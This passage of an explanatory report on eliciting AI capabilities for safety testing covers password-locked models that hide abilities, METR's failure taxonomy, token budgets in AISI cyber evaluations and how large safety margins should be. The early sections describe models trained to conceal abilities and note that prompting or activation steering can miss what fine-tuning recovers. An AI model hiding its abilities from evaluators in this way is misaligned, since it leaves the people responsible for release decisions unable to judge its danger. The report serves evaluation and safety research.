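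Fine-tuning on good examples worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. But examples from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

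The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model became better than Llama but often stayed far below its true level, however many examples it got. In a task that required explaining errors in code, even good reference answers left a large gap. When given the password, the locked model imitated another model, and examples from that model nearly closed the gap, so the locked model already had the ability. The researchers say this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

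The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the program trained it on 64 of the best answers, and the cycle repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning failed completely. A very low success rate is hard to tell from zero, and it also leaves reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward.

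In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to hide abilities more thoroughly with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations directly, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. An evaluator who can prompt the model but can't fine-tune it could therefore mistake a hidden ability for a missing one.

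In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately hid an ability the model already had. Abilities that go unnoticed for ordinary reasons may be easier or harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained from the start with a password took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it later. The models are also old and small. The experiments are mainly useful for checking elicitation methods, since a method that misses an ability known to be there can't support a claim that another model lacks an ability.

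### Which failures to fix

Most users who underestimate a model miss an opportunity, but in safety testing an underestimate can lead a company to release a model that is more dangerous than anyone realized. Evaluators therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what the model could do if someone applied more skill, money or time.

Companion guidelines on elicitation, also from METR (2024), offer a way to decide which failures count. METR divides them into three types:

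- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model refuses to take part, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or be unable to use information from much earlier in its context.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes.

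Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks. They fix every spurious failure and continue until they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears there, they fix it and run the task again, or count the task as a success. They don't correct "real" failures at this point, because if they coached the model through a test task, the result would no longer measure what the model can do.

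METR is right to put "real" in quotation marks, because a "real" failure may come from the model or from software that nobody has yet made the effort to build. For example, METR lists the difficulty of compressing a long task's history into a limited context as a "real" failure, but this is a limit of the system's design as much as of the model.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to improve the score. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check whether the procedure finds the hidden ability. The guidelines were informed guesses when METR published them, because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation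 bodies, still refers readers to the protocol accompanying the guidelines for tests of agents.

In 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a similar effort to make this work more systematic. Under the protocol, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the data they use for elicitation. They also report changes that didn't help. These reports are especially valuable to anyone claiming a ceiling, because the strength of that claim depends on which changes people have tried.

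### How scores depend on tokens

AISI's results from 2026 show that tests with a limited token budget can understate what models can do. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models kept improving at larger budgets than older ones did. Irregular found the same pattern on its own tasks, but AISI warns that it may not hold outside cybersecurity.

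A fixed token budget is most misleading on long tasks, where a low limit makes models look incapable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that tasks which take people longer also need more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The same work estimates the best models' time horizon, which is the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which they succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Estimated progress over the past year is also about 60% faster at the higher limit. AISI still uses the lower limit for some comparisons because, as it explains in another analysis, the models otherwise succeed too often for their time horizon to be calculated. Results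 at the lower limit are reasonable for tracking a trend but would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

### Enhancements measured as training compute

Elicitation techniques improve different benchmarks, so it is hard to compare them or to say how much room a safety margin should leave. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and reaching that score without it would take compute C′, then the compute-equivalent gain is

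C′ / C.

Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those benchmarks the tools helped more than that much extra training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
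| An agent framework (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific data, plus a majority vote | More than 6 on two science benchmarks, more than 2,000 on two in mathematics | More than 16 times (science), more than 64 times (mathematics) |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people other than the developer could afford it.

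The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most gains are also specific to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. For example, a calculator can improve arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute, but do nothing for translation. The techniques date from 2023 or earlier, and many current models already reason step by step and use tools, so adding those gains to the models' measured performance would count them twice. Multiplying the gains from two techniques can also overstate their combined effect, because both may fix the same mistakes.

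### How large a margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. The size of this buffer depends on what the evaluators have already tried. If they tested a model without tools or repeated attempts, a buffer equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would be too small for most of the techniques in the survey. If their tests already included the best known tools and designs, the buffer has to cover only larger budgets and undiscovered techniques.

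A token limit can make a model seem well below a danger threshold that it would exceed with more tokens. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 8-hour cyber tasks, and its test with 2.5 million tokens gives a result of 2 hours, an apparent fourfold margin. AISI's figures put the frontier at about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, well past this hypothetical threshold, with no change to the model. At AISI's prices, a run with the larger token budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense would deter few attackers.

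Who will have access to the model also matters, and METR's protocol adjusts the measured score for the decision at hand. A company that publishes a model's parameters has to allow for years of fine-tuning by strangers, while one that keeps the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it. *when does capability elicitation bound risk* adds that an evaluator may be trying to bound either what a person could achieve by modifying the model or building software around it, or what the model might do by itself if something in its ordinary use unlocked dangerous behaviour. Skilled testers can stand in for the person, but it is less clear that their efforts would cover whatever the model might meet in use.

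The best evidence for the size of a margin would come from comparing a model's score at release with the best score anyone has since obtained from the same model. OpenAI's two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so evaluators who had tested Sol without them would have needed a margin at least that large. METR recommends checking projections against later performance in this way. A collection of such comparisons would be a better guide than a fixed multiple, though it would still miss techniques that nobody has discovered.

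### When to stop

Evaluators can always try another prompt, so they could go on testing forever without concluding that a model lacks an ability. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities in the time it had, partly because many of the failures still looked fixable. Showing statistically that a success rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a success, which at $10 a run would cost $30,000 for one task and one set-up.

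METR asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. They don't have to prove that no technique would work, since another team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that does. The conclusion then applies to a stated set of changes, such as "below 3% with these tools, these prompts and 50 million tokens", and anyone who doubts it can suggest what else to try.

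METR treats a model as above the threshold until tests show otherwise, which also keeps an unfinished test from postponing a decision. The developer therefore bears the consequences of uncertainty and has a reason to fund better tests. The rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, and METR accepts that because it sees its tests as an early warning. Crossing the threshold may only mean pausing to gather better evidence.

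AISI and Irregular suggest setting the budget of each run by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a company that wants to do many tasks cheaply. It is less suitable as a safety limit, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

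Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities by treating too many failures as spurious, as METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges. Scores can also be too high because the model memorized a solution or a faulty scoring program accepted wrong answers. METR advises evaluators to look for specific evidence before they exclude a suspiciously good result, because a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in dismissing its successes.

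The table below matches common patterns to their most likely explanation and a useful next test.

| Observed pattern | Likely limit | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises with the budget, final accuracy doesn't | The selector | Replace the selector with an answer key, then try a better verifier |
| Both are still rising at the largest budget | The budget | Raise it again, and report the score as a lower bound |
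| Both are flat, and many runs ended at a turn, time or context limit | The rules of the test | Remove the limit and repeat the runs |
| Both are flat near the top of the scale | The benchmark | Use harder tasks |
| Many failures are refusals, crashes or badly formatted answers | Prompts, settings or bugs | Fix them and repeat the runs |
| The score jumps when one stage gets correct answers | That stage | Test the stage alone with more budget, other prompts and another model |
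| Accuracy rises when the text is shorter | Context load | Add irrelevant text to confirm it, then try several sizes of piece |
| Accuracy falls when the task is divided | Handoffs | Give each call the notes and the full history together |
| An expert's design succeeds where the model's own designs fail | Finding the plan | Put the expert's plan in the prompt of a single call |
| A few training examples produce a large gain | Elicitation | Test on tasks unlike the examples |
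| Nothing succeeds after every change on a stated list | Possibly the model | Calculate the upper bound, split the hardest step further and have another team try |
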